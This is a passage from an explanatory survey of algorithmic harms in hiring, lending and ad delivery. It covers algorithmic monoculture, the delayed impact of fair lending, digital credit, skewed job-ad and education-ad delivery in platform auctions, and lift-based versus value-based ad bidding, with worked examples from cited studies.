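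The demographic figures are reliable because the company had these details for every applicant. The hiring figures are estimates, since many of the applicants chosen by the models never had an interview. Li and colleagues estimated their outcomes by reweighting interviewed applicants with similar records. This assumes that applicants with similar records would do equally well whether or not recruiters had chosen to interview them. That assumption failed in the referral example, but it had better support here. Recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond what was in the data. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. If recruiters had been spotting hidden quality, the strict recruiters' choices should have done better.

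A narrower comparison covers only applicants who were interviewed, so it doesn't require guessing whether the others would have been hired. When the algorithm without the bonus disagreed with a model of the recruiters' choices, the company hired 17% to 20% of the applicants the algorithm preferred and 5% to 8% of those the recruiter model preferred.

None of this was a live trial, and the outcome variable is the company's own hiring decision. Job performance ratings existed for only 296 people in the training data. Higher algorithm scores went with somewhat better ratings, though not always significantly. The gain from learning is less certain than the gain over the recruiters. By the end of the 16-month test, the versions with and without the exploration bonus had about the same estimated hiring rate, and Li and colleagues detected no significant difference between them before then. The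 evidence that exploration helps comes from a simulation in which they made Black applicants' chances of being hired rise steadily during 2018. The version with the bonus detected the change much sooner, because the other version was interviewing so few Black applicants.

The bonus depended only partly on data about applicants' race. Without data on race, ethnicity or sex, the model still chose Black or Hispanic applicants 14% of the time. A quota that matched the applicant pool within each batch of 100 did much worse, with an estimated hiring rate of about 10%, because it forced the model to choose from each group on a fixed schedule, regardless of who applied.

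### Refused by every employer

An applicant wrongly refused by one employer can try another. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If they all use the same model with the same cut-off, the chance is 50%. Each employer's records look the same in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference alone. Researchers call reliance on the same or similar algorithms *algorithmic monoculture*.

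The 50% figure depends on employers using a fixed cut-off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers firms that each hire the top-ranked candidate still available. Once one firm has hired the top candidate, the next must choose someone else, so being refused by one firm doesn't mean being refused by all. This objection is strongest where employers must fill a set number of places. It is weaker for early screening, where the same few people can pass every employer's screen and collect interviews they don't need.

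In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues measured how often commercial systems fail on the same cases. They compared three systems, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on each of eleven datasets for recognising spoken commands, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, the systems' error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If the errors were independent, all three systems would fail on about 2.7% of cases, but they all failed on 12.9%. Shared failures were more common than independence predicts in every dataset.

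Improving one system did little for the cases that all three had got wrong. On average, these cases made up 27% of those where the system could have improved, but only 10% of its actual gains. Toups and colleagues did not study hiring or lending, and "failure" in their data means a wrong answer, whereas a rejected job applicant may have been unsuitable for the job.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on real applicants from the vendor pymetrics, which screened about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to tell the employer's current staff from random people in the vendor's database. The models differed, but most of the games were the same and applicants could not replay them for 330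 days, so their results carried over from one employer to the next.

Of people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have gotten none. Bommasani and colleagues' headline figure, that 4% of people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation, represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten. At every number of applications, more people got no recommendation than would be expected if rejections were independent.

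Some of this excess would occur without any shared vendor. If one applicant in ten is poorly qualified, and each of ten employers independently rejects such applicants 90% of the time and half of all applicants overall, then all ten will reject about 3.5% of applicants. The figure would be 0.1% if every applicant had the same chance of rejection. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. They compare their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections coincided about as often as they would if companies decided independently. But the résumés in that experiment were designed to be about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that would make rejections coincide. This makes the comparison weaker evidence against the shared vendor than it appears.

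In a simulation using the hiring vendor's own models, Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. When applicants tried only jobs linked by other people's applications to those they had already tried, it took 25 applications each to bring the share of applicants with no recommendation below 0.1%. It would have taken ten if the outcomes had been independent.

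Some applicants may be refused by every employer even when employers use different products. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers whose preferences were random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but about 20% got none when each employer used a randomly chosen language model. The simulation doesn't measure how many of those people were poor fits for the job. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that a shift to language models would bring new patterns of exclusion rather than continue old ones, so past discrimination may be a poor guide to who gets shut out.

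For lenders, monoculture also makes selective labels harder to fix. If every lender refuses the same people, nobody has a record of how they repay. The first lender to lend to them would bear the losses from defaults, while its competitors could learn from the results through credit bureaus.

### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Monoculture can also hurt the firms that adopt it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

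The result requires two conditions. Let $\pi$ and $\sigma$ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, with $\pi_1$ the value of the candidate whom $\pi$ puts first and $\pi_2$ the value of the one it puts second. One condition is that

$$E[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0$$

One condition is that when the rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second, which makes an independent ranking valuable to the firm that hires second. The other is that this firm does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to remain. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under these conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that each firm would adopt whatever its rival did, even though both firms would do better if neither used it.

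For example, suppose three candidates are worth £20,000, £10,000 and nothing to either firm. Ranking errors follow Mallows' model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. The factor is 0.5 for the recruiters, so a ranking with one wrong pair is half as likely as the correct one, and 0.46 for the algorithm. The recruiters then put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm 59.8%. The table gives a firm's expected value from its hire.

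| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | £12,415 | £12,288 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | £12,766 | £12,358 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get £12,358 each. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have got £12,415. When both firms use the same ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, and any mistake at the top of the list affects both hires.

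The loss is small, at about 0.5%, and the trap exists only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. A less accurate algorithm isn't worth using once the rival has it, and a more accurate one makes both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But both papers measure welfare by the value of the hires, so their results don't show whether it is fair for the same applicants to lose every time.

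### When more lending lowers a group's scores

Acceptance can also do harm. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu and colleagues model what a loan does to the borrower's credit score. Repayment raises the score and default lowers it, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. If $\rho$ is the probability of repayment, $c_+$ the gain from repaying and $c_-$ the (negative) change after a default, the expected change is

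$$\Delta = c_+\,\rho + c_-\,(1-\rho)$$

Suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. In a group of 400 people, 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 100 have a 70% chance, 100 have a 50% chance and 100 have a 40% chance. The lender earns £100 on a repaid loan, loses £400 on a default, and lends to the safest people first.

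| Loans made | Average score change across the group | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +13.1 | £5,000 |
| 200 | +15.0 | £0 |
| 300 | +5.6 | −£15,000 |
| 400 | −9.4 | −£35,000 |

Suppose a lender would approve 100 of a group's 400 applicants on its own, but a rule requires it to approve them at the same rate as another group. If that rate is 50%, the lender makes 200 loans and the group's average score rises more than it would without the rule. At 75%, the average still rises, but less than it would without the rule. At 100%, it falls. Because the effect depends on the rate, a regulator can't tell from equal approval rates alone whether the group is better off.

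The lender in this example breaks even only at a repayment chance of 80%, so it is more cautious than the borrowers' interests require. Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption, under which a lender that simply maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. The assumption is less plausible for very expensive credit. If the lender earned £600 on each repaid loan, it would profit from lending to people with a 50% chance of repaying, although their scores would fall by 37.5 points on average.

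A credit score is only a proxy for how a borrower is doing, and it doesn't reflect what the loan paid for, such as urgent medicine. The model also assumes that the lender knows each person's chance of repaying, but selective labels make this doubtful for the people a new rule would bring in. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes training models under explicit limits on later harm instead of assuming that a fairness rule will prevent it. This requires a measure of the later effects of the lender's existing decisions, which an ordinary repayment record doesn't provide.

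### Small loans by phone

Researchers have measured such effects for digital loans, the small, short-term loans that lenders in Africa and elsewhere offer over mobile phones, often after an automated decision. A review on VoxEU counts three rigorous evaluations, in Kenya, Nigeria and Malawi, and reports that none found substantial negative effects. The Kenyan study found that households with access to M-Shwari, which charges 7.5% for a 30-day loan, coped better with risks.

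The Nigerian study avoids the problem of selective labels because the researchers arranged for the lender to approve some applicants at random. They enrolled people who installed the lender's app between August 2019 and February 2020, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users*. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) report in *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* that approval substantially raised subjective well-being after three months among people the lender would otherwise have refused. Approval for a larger loan made no difference. This suggests that the lender's usual rule turned away people who would have felt better off with a loan, though three months is a short time for debt problems to develop.

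*Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2022) compared people just above and below an eligibility cut-off for digital loans in Malawi and found that access to loans did not harm their financial well-being. But most borrowers repaid late and incurred high fees, and many did not understand the terms. A short financial lesson by phone improved borrowers' knowledge and slightly improved repayment, but it also increased demand for loans. The comparison provides little evidence about people far below the cut-off, who might find repayment harder.

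Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* likewise finds modest improvements in subjective well-being for the average consumer. It adds that the average loan was under $3 in half of the welfare studies, which may limit the size of any effect. These results are therefore weak evidence about bigger debts, such as the £300 loans at about 600% interest that Dobbie and colleagues studied in Britain.

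## How an ad auction skews who sees an opportunity

On the large advertising platforms, an automated auction determines who sees a job advertisement. People who never see it seldom find out that there was anything to apply for, and unlike rejected applicants, they don't appear in the employer's files. Researchers have tested these auctions by buying advertisements, and several found that men and women, or Black and White users, saw different opportunities even though the advertiser had asked to reach everyone.

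### From eligible audience to winning bid

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria, such as all adults in one US state. The advertiser also sets a budget and picks an objective, which may be views, clicks or a later step such as an application. Advertisers rarely bid by hand. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook bids for the advertiser within the budget. Platforms may also spread the spending over the campaign. Each time an eligible user opens the site and there is room for an ad, the platform runs an auction among all the ads whose audience includes that user.

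The highest bid does not always win. Facebook ranks advertisements by what it calls total value, which combines the bid with two judgements by the platform:

$$\text{Total Value} = \text{Advertiser Bid} \times \text{Estimated Action Rate} + \text{Ad Quality Score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser is paying for. Multiplying it by the bid converts a price per click into an expected value per view. In the 2019 wording that Ali and colleagues quote, Facebook made the individual user's likely interest part of the last term rather than the estimated action rate, but a favourable prediction raises the total either way.

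Suppose an employer bids $2.00 per click, its advertisement has a quality score of 0.005, and the strongest rival has a total value of 0.030. For a user with an estimated action rate of 1.5%, the employer's total value is 2.00 × 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.035, so it wins and the user sees the job. For a user with a rate of 1.0%, the total is 0.025, so the rival's advertisement appears instead. The employer wins only when the estimated rate is above 1.25%, so the difference between 15 and 10 expected clicks per thousand views determines whether a user sees the job.

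Rivals vary from one auction to the next, so the result is less extreme than all-or-nothing, but the skew remains. If the best rival's total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.020 and 0.040, the employer wins 75% of its auctions for users rated at 1.5% and 25% for users rated at 1.0%. With equal numbers of men at the higher rate and women at the lower one, men get three times as many views as women, although their predicted interest is only 1.5 times as high. This can happen even if the platform doesn't know anyone's sex, because differences in men's and women's past behaviour are enough to cause it.

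### Price, prediction and real differences in interest

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, name three main reasons an advertiser can lose the auction for a user: predicted relevance, competition from other advertisers, and differences in how often groups actually engage with an advertisement. The table continues the example with a man the employer reaches and two women it doesn't.

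| User | Estimated action rate | Employer's total | Best rival's total | Sees the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1.5% | 0.035 | 0.030 | Yes |
| Woman with a lower predicted rate | 1.0% | 0.025 | 0.030 | No |
| Woman whom other advertisers value more | 1.5% | 0.035 | 0.040 | No |

The woman in the last row is as likely to click as the man, but a shop is willing to pay more for her attention. The employer could reach her by bidding about $2.34. An advertiser on a small budget will usually do better by spending on users who are cheaper to reach, and an automatic bidder that maximizes clicks per dollar will do this without the employer's input.

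The other woman misses the job because of a prediction, which may be right or wrong. If women like her really do click 1.0% of the time, the groups have different base rates, and even a perfect predictor would produce the skew. Corpus and Koenecke cite Baumann and co-authors as saying that forcing equal delivery in such a case lowers the system's performance. If these women would click 1.5% of the time, the model has learned a stereotype, and the employer loses clicks because of it. That mistake can persist, like a lender's mistake about a group it always refuses, because the platform collects few of the clicks that would correct it. An outsider who sees only the make-up of the audience can't tell which case applies.

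### A fraction of a cent

The best-known evidence on price comes from an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) analysed a field test in which the advertiser explicitly wanted men and women alike to see the ad, but fewer women than men saw it. According to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian business institute, 20% more men than women saw it, which would be about 55 men for every 45 women, and the gap was wider among younger people.

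Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did, as Ali and colleagues note, so lack of interest does not explain this result. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that advertisers prize younger women as an audience, which makes it more expensive to show them any advertisement, so an algorithm that simply minimises cost shows this one to men instead. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that showing it to a woman cost a tiny fraction of a cent more, and that a click cost about 12 cents for either sex.

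At 12 cents a click, a view costs 0.18 cents if 1.5% of viewers click and 0.144 cents if 1.2% do. Women's higher click rate could therefore make each view by a woman more expensive, even if the price per click is the same for both sexes. A system that buys views as cheaply as possible would then avoid the people who were most interested. This is specification gaming relative to the advertiser's intention, which was to reach both sexes.

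Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running one advertisement at daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changing nothing else. Men made up more than 55% of the people the ad reached at very low budgets and less than 45% at high budgets. The pattern appeared among all US users and in a narrower audience built from random phone numbers. This is stronger evidence than the STEM campaign because the researchers controlled the budget. It also means that two employers who advertise the same job to the same people can reach different proportions of men and women because one has a smaller budget.

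### Images that viewers could not see

To study relevance, Ali and colleagues varied the content of ads while keeping the budget and target audience fixed. A bodybuilding ad went to an audience that was more than 75% male on average, and a cosmetics ad went to one that was more than 90% female. When the ads contained only a blank picture and a link, their audiences still differed a little, at 48% and 40% male respectively. Adding the text and headline hardly changed that difference, and adding the picture produced most of the gap.

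Two experiments make it unlikely that Facebook learned this from the first viewers, by showing the advertisement to everyone and then following the clicks. In one, the researchers ran both campaigns for about six and a half hours and then swapped the pictures. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, although neither sex's click rate had changed significantly.

In the other experiment, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that each looked like a plain white square to a person but still contained the image data. When they targeted all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible masculine pictures and about 45% men for the invisible feminine ones, much the same as for the visible versions. Since viewers couldn't see any difference between the pictures, Facebook's software had evidently classified them and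 steered each one before anyone responded to it.

The researchers did not know how the classifier worked or how accurate its predictions were. Men may well be more interested in bodybuilding, but the experiments establish that Facebook acted on a prediction about groups of people rather than on their response to the advertisement.

### Working out race from a map

Facebook reported the age, sex and location of an advertisement's recipients but not their race. To infer race, Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's name, address and race. An advertiser can upload a list of people and have the platform show an advertisement only to them. The researchers uploaded lists of White voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another, so each recipient's location indicated their race.

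Suppose the list contains only White voters around Raleigh and only Black voters around Charlotte. If 600 of 1,000 recipients are in Raleigh, then 600 are White. That might mean people in Raleigh were online more that day, so a careful tester runs the experiment again with the groups swapped. If 600 recipients are again in Raleigh, the cause is the place, but if 600 are now in Charlotte, White users are getting more of the views wherever they live. About 10% of the recipients were outside the chosen markets, perhaps because they had moved or were travelling, so the researchers could not classify them.

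The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each, with the same target audience, budget and hours. Ads for lumber-industry jobs reached an audience that was more than 90% male and more than 70% White, while ads for janitors reached one that was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black. Most of the differences between pairs of jobs remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

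Competition from other advertisers can't explain these gaps, since all the job advertisements competed against the same rivals for the same users at the same time. The figures for sex are firmer than those for race. Facebook reported recipients' sex directly, but their race was inferred from their cities, and the job advertisements used only one arrangement of the voter list. If lumber jobs appealed more in the cities where the list was White, that difference would look like a racial gap. The researchers guarded against this in their tests of housing advertisements by using both arrangements, and the audience still ranged from about 51% to more than 72% Black, depending on the property. They also warn that their results describe only the advertisements they ran, not lumberjack advertisements in general.

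### Two employers with the same job

Facebook could have answered that more men than women are qualified to fell trees. This matters legally because US employment law lets employers prefer candidates with qualifications that a job genuinely requires. A platform that shows a job ad to people who can do the job is serving the employer, and this may produce a gap between the sexes even if the system is working properly.

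Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to exclude this explanation. They looked for pairs of employers that offered nearly the same job but employed different proportions of men and women. A driver who can deliver pizza for Domino's can deliver groceries for Instacart, yet 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The researchers ran both advertisements at the same time to the same audience, so who was online, what other advertisers were bidding and how many people were qualified affected both equally. If the platform still showed the Instacart job to relatively more women, it was reproducing the make-up of the existing workforces.

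The test compares the two sets of recipients with each other, because an outsider doesn't know how many eligible men and women were online. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be women's shares of the people shown each advertisement, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of people, and $s$ the share of women in the two groups combined. The test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{s(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

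Without any real difference, chance alone would produce a value beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time.

The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021, with the objective set to conversions so that the platform would look for people likely to act on the advertisement. On Facebook they also ran each pair three times with the objective set to reach, to get as many viewers as possible. The table shows how many runs had a significant gap.

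| Job | Employers (typical workforce) | Facebook, conversions | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% men), Instacart (over 50% women) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% women), Netflix (35% women in technical jobs) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (car dealers, 18% women), Reeds Jewelers (jewellery shops, 62% women) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

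Facebook's gaps followed the makeup of the existing workforce. They were smaller when the employer asked for viewers (the "reach" objective) than when it asked for applicants, so an employer seeking applicants may unknowingly increase the skew. But the gaps remained even with reach, so the advertiser's choice of objective probably does not explain all of the skew.

Only one result on LinkedIn was significant, and only barely, with a $Z$ of 2.15. The paper is also inconsistent about which way that run skewed. The result may be due to chance, since nine independent tests with no real skew have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result.

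The other eight LinkedIn results are weaker evidence of even delivery than they appear. LinkedIn did not report recipients' sex, so the researchers used a list of men from some counties and women from others, and inferred sex from the county. LinkedIn also hid the location when two or fewer people in a county had seen the advertisement, which removed 31% to 44% of the recipients in the runs the paper breaks down. In one of those runs, the remaining audience was 233 women and 241 men for Domino's (49.2% women), and 232 women and 194 men for Instacart (54.5% women), which gives a $Z$ of about 1.6. With samples of that size, the gap had to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to be significant. The tests could therefore have missed a modest skew on LinkedIn, though probably not a very large one.

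Comparing ads for jobs that require the same qualifications does not control for differences in interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an ad for a job at a jeweller's and less likely to click on one for a job at a car dealer's. If so, Facebook's predictions were accurate, and the skew came from actual differences in click rates rather than a stereotype. The paired design cannot distinguish between these two explanations. It does remove the most convenient legal defence, that the skew reflects differences in qualifications, because liking an employer's brand is not a qualification for the job.

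### Colleges with different student bodies

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the paired design to race. Its ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024. Meta, Facebook's owner, had by then begun to correct the delivery of housing, employment and credit ads, but the correction did not cover education ads.

In the United States, 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public ones. The researchers matched three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. At Strayer University, for example, 79% of students were Black, against 7% at Colorado State University. The researchers inferred recipients' race from voter lists and location, as before, and repeated every test with the groups swapped.

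With neutral pictures of a campus or logo, the Black share of recipients was 2 to 7 percentage points higher for the for-profit college than for the public one in all six tests, and five of the gaps were statistically significant. With ads like those the colleges ran, the gaps grew to between 9 and 13 points, and all six were significant. The colleges contributed to that increase, because for-profit colleges more often pictured Black students and public colleges more often pictured White students. The researchers chose example ads that reflected this difference, so the neutral results are the better measure of what the platform added on its own.

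In these tests, the extra exposure may cause the harm. Imana and colleagues cite research that students at for-profit colleges default more on their loans and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. They also tested three for-profit colleges from a government list of those sued or fined by the authorities over deceptive marketing. In two of the three pairs, a significantly larger share of the people who saw the for-profit college's ad were Black. A rule against showing a group too few opportunities would not, by itself, cover this kind of skew.

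The paired colleges are less closely matched than the two driving jobs. The colleges can differ in academic standing and reputation, and some users may know one better than the other. The researchers reduced the influence of family and local ties by avoiding elite colleges and advertising to people who mostly lived far from the campuses, but they could not remove every difference in familiarity.

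### A government campaign on Google

These audits describe Facebook and LinkedIn as they were when the researchers bought the advertisements, and Meta has since changed how it delivers job advertisements. More recently, Corpus and Koenecke analysed a real campaign on Google Search, in which a US state agency promoted a website with advice and grants for small businesses. Women were underrepresented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted the campaign to reach men and women equally.

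The agency ran two versions for 31 weeks in 2024, with identical settings apart from the objective. Among users to whom Google had assigned a sex, the version that maximised clicks showed 55% of its advertisements to men. The version that maximised conversions (here, a second click on something useful within the website) showed 48.6% to men, and neither sex consistently saw more of them from week to week. Men clicked on the first version more often than women did, while women who saw the second were slightly more likely than men to go on to use the site. Both patterns are what one would expect if delivery followed base rates of engagement. If it did, the agency's choice between two reasonable-sounding objectives helped determine who heard about the grants.

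Corpus and Koenecke say they can't isolate the cause, and the campaign lacked the paired advertisement that would have helped them do so. They compared the audience with the state's population, not with the people who made business-related searches. If more men than women made those searches, an auction that treated everyone alike would also have reached more men. Google's labels are inferences, and the calculation leaves out users whose sex Google could not infer.

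For six weeks in early 2025, the agency tried to remedy this by splitting the budget between campaigns aimed at men and campaigns aimed at women. In the click-maximising version, spending on men and women was almost exactly equal, but men still received 52.2% of the views. A view by a woman therefore cost roughly 10% more than a view by a man, the same kind of price difference that Lambrecht and Tucker had found.

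Splitting the audience this way excludes people without a label, who the researchers think are more likely to be poor or non-binary. The agency therefore also ran campaigns aimed at one sex plus the unlabelled users. These were cheaper, but men's share of the views was 54.7%, not statistically significantly different from the original 55%. An advertiser can buy a more balanced audience, but must pay more and may leave some people out.

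### The dispute over relevance

Platforms defend relevance predictions on the grounds that users see fewer ads they don't care about and advertisers pay less for each response. This is a fair description of much advertising. When Ali and colleagues promoted lists of the year's best albums, the audience for country music was 80% White and the audience for hip-hop was 13% White. They accept that such a result could be the system working as intended, and a concert promoter who sells more tickets this way has no reason to object.

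Critics answer that an employer who selects everyone eligible has said whom it wants to reach. In one lawsuit, Facebook argued that its advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues call that claim misleading because the platform makes a second selection within the audience the advertiser chose. They also contrast Facebook with newspapers and television. Anyone can see ads meant for other people by buying a different paper, but a Facebook user has no practical way to see the job ads that the platform has predicted she won't want.

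The number of clicks lost by showing an ad equally to men and women depends on whether the predictions are right. In the earlier example, 750 of every 1,000 views went to men, who click 1.5% of the time, and 250 to women, who click 1.0% of the time. That yields 13.75 clicks on average. An even split yields 12.5, or 9% fewer, but doubles the average number of women who click, from 2.5 to 5. If the prediction about women is only a stereotype and they would click as often as men, an even split loses no clicks, although it may still cost more money where ads shown to women are more expensive.

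An employer might or might not accept 9% fewer clicks in exchange for a wider choice of applicants. Usually nobody asks, so it is often unclear whether the system has gamed the employer's goal or only had a side effect on the people who never saw the job. The effect on those people may matter legally even if neither the employer nor the platform cares about it.

In the United States, it is unsettled how far employment discrimination law applies to advertising platforms, and whether platforms can rely on the federal immunity for publishers of other people's content. In their study of job advertisements, Imana and colleagues argue that a platform may be responsible for skew even when the advertiser chose an objective that encourages it, since only the platform controls how the objective works.

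In February 2025, the Dutch Institute for Human Rights concluded that Meta had discriminated by sex in how it showed job advertisements to Facebook users in the Netherlands. France's Défenseur des droits, a similar independent authority, found in October 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision. Neither body's findings bind a company as a court judgment does.

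Ali and colleagues suggest that platforms could, for example, move job advertisements into a separate listing that users search themselves, or switch off relevance predictions for them. Without those predictions, price would still affect who sees an advertisement, so employers with small budgets could still miss the users whom other advertisers want most. To get an even audience, a platform has to measure who is seeing each advertisement and adjust its bids to correct any imbalance, as Meta began to do in 2023 with its Variance Reduction System.

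## Advertising that optimises clicks and credited sales

Many people who buy after seeing an advertisement would have bought anyway, so an advertisement can be followed by sales and still bring its advertiser nothing. Advertisers want *incremental conversions*, which are sales or sign-ups that would not have happened without the advertisement. Platforms can't log these directly, because they can't observe what a person who saw the advertisement would have done without it. They instead record *credited sales*, which are purchases that follow a view or a click within a set period.

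### Two kinds of customer

Suppose a shop pays $20 for each credited sale. People like user A shop there regularly. This week, 10% of them will buy without seeing the advertisement, and 10.5% will buy if they see it. People like user B hardly know the shop, and 1% of them will buy without seeing the advertisement and 3% if they see it. The table shows the results of advertising to 1,000 people of each kind.

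| | 1,000 people like A | 1,000 people like B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales without the advertisement | 100 | 10 |
| Credited sales | 105 | 30 |
| Incremental conversions | 5 | 20 |
| Cost to the shop | $2,100 | $600 |
| Cost per incremental conversion | $420 | $30 |

If the campaign has room for only 1,000 views, showing the ad to the regulars gives the shop 115 sales, 105 from the regulars and 10 from the newcomers. Showing it to the newcomers gives the shop 130 sales. But the campaign report will show 105 sales in the first case and 30 in the second, at $20 each in both.

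A model trained on credited sales will learn to target regular customers even if nobody instructs it to, because the inputs that best predict a purchase after an advertisement are often signs that somebody was already about to buy, such as an earlier order or a product left in the basket. The model's estimates of 10.5% and 3% are both correct, but choosing the regulars is specification gaming relative to the shop's intention. Any company that earns its money from credited sales benefits from this choice.

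Clicks have the same weakness. A regular customer may click on an advertisement because it is the quickest way to a shop she was going to visit anyway.

### Credit for the last advertisement

Advertisers often buy advertising from several companies and need an attribution rule to decide which company gets credit for a sale. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2015) describes last-touch attribution as the industry standard. This rule gives full credit to the company that showed the buyer the last relevant advertisement. If a shopper sees a shop's advertisement through one company on Monday and through another on Wednesday, then buys on Thursday, the second company gets all the credit. Some rules split the credit, which is fairer to the first company, but the two companies still share credit for a full sale even if neither advertisement made any difference.

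In the campaigns that Xu, Shao and colleagues observed, usually more than 90% of purchases and other actions came from people to whom the researchers' own company had not shown the advertiser's ad. Under last-touch attribution, an advertising company can therefore get credit for sales by showing ads to people who are already about to buy.

### Bidding on the difference

Xu, Shao and colleagues propose a different bid for demand-side platforms, which are companies that bid for ad space on advertisers' behalf. Let $p$ be the probability that a user buys after seeing the advertisement, $\Delta p$ the part of that probability that the advertisement adds, and $c$ the advertiser's payment per credited sale. The usual *value-based* bid is $c \times p$. The *lift-based* bid is

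$$\beta \times \Delta p, \qquad \beta = c \times \frac{\bar{p}}{\overline{\Delta p}}$$

where the bars mean averages over all users. The ratio scales the bids up, because a bidder that multiplied the small $\Delta p$ by an ordinary $c$ would seldom win an auction.

If there are equal numbers of people like A and B, the average $p$ is 6.75% and the average $\Delta p$ is 1.25%, so $\beta$ is $108. The two kinds of bidder then rank the same people by value in opposite orders.

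| | Value-based bid | Lift-based bid |
|---|---|---|
| Person like A | $2.10 | $0.54 |
| Person like B | $0.60 | $2.16 |

Suppose the strongest rival bids $1 for everyone, and the winner of each auction pays the second-highest bid. The value-based bidder buys views by people like A for $1 and earns $2.10 on each, for a profit of $1.10. The lift-based bidder buys views by people like B for $1 and earns 60 cents on each. It loses 40 cents per view, although it brings the shop four times as many incremental conversions.

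The same problem arises with other numbers. In an auction with only one bidder of each kind, the value-based one bids $\alpha p$. It wins only when the lift-based bid is lower, and it pays that lower bid, so it pays less than $\alpha$ per credited sale. The lift-based bidder pays its rival's bid of $\alpha p$ for every view it wins, or exactly $\alpha$ per credited sale. Xu, Shao and colleagues prove that when both bidders earn the same number of credits, the lift-based one brings the advertiser more sales but always has higher costs.

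They tested this on Yahoo's demand-side platform with five advertisers. They divided users at random into three equal groups. One group saw no advertisements from the test, and each of the two bidders spent half the budget on one of the other groups. The table shows how many actions, such as purchases, each advertiser recorded within three weeks.

| Advertiser | No advertisements | Value-based bidder | Lift-based bidder | Credited actions, each bidder |
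|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 714 | 826 | 50 |
| 2 | 823 | 896 | 980 | 80 |
| 3 | 1,438 | 1,477 | 1,509 | 240 |
| 4 | 1,892 | 2,016 | 2,471 | 200 |
| 5 | 5,610 | 6,708 | 8,291 | 500 |

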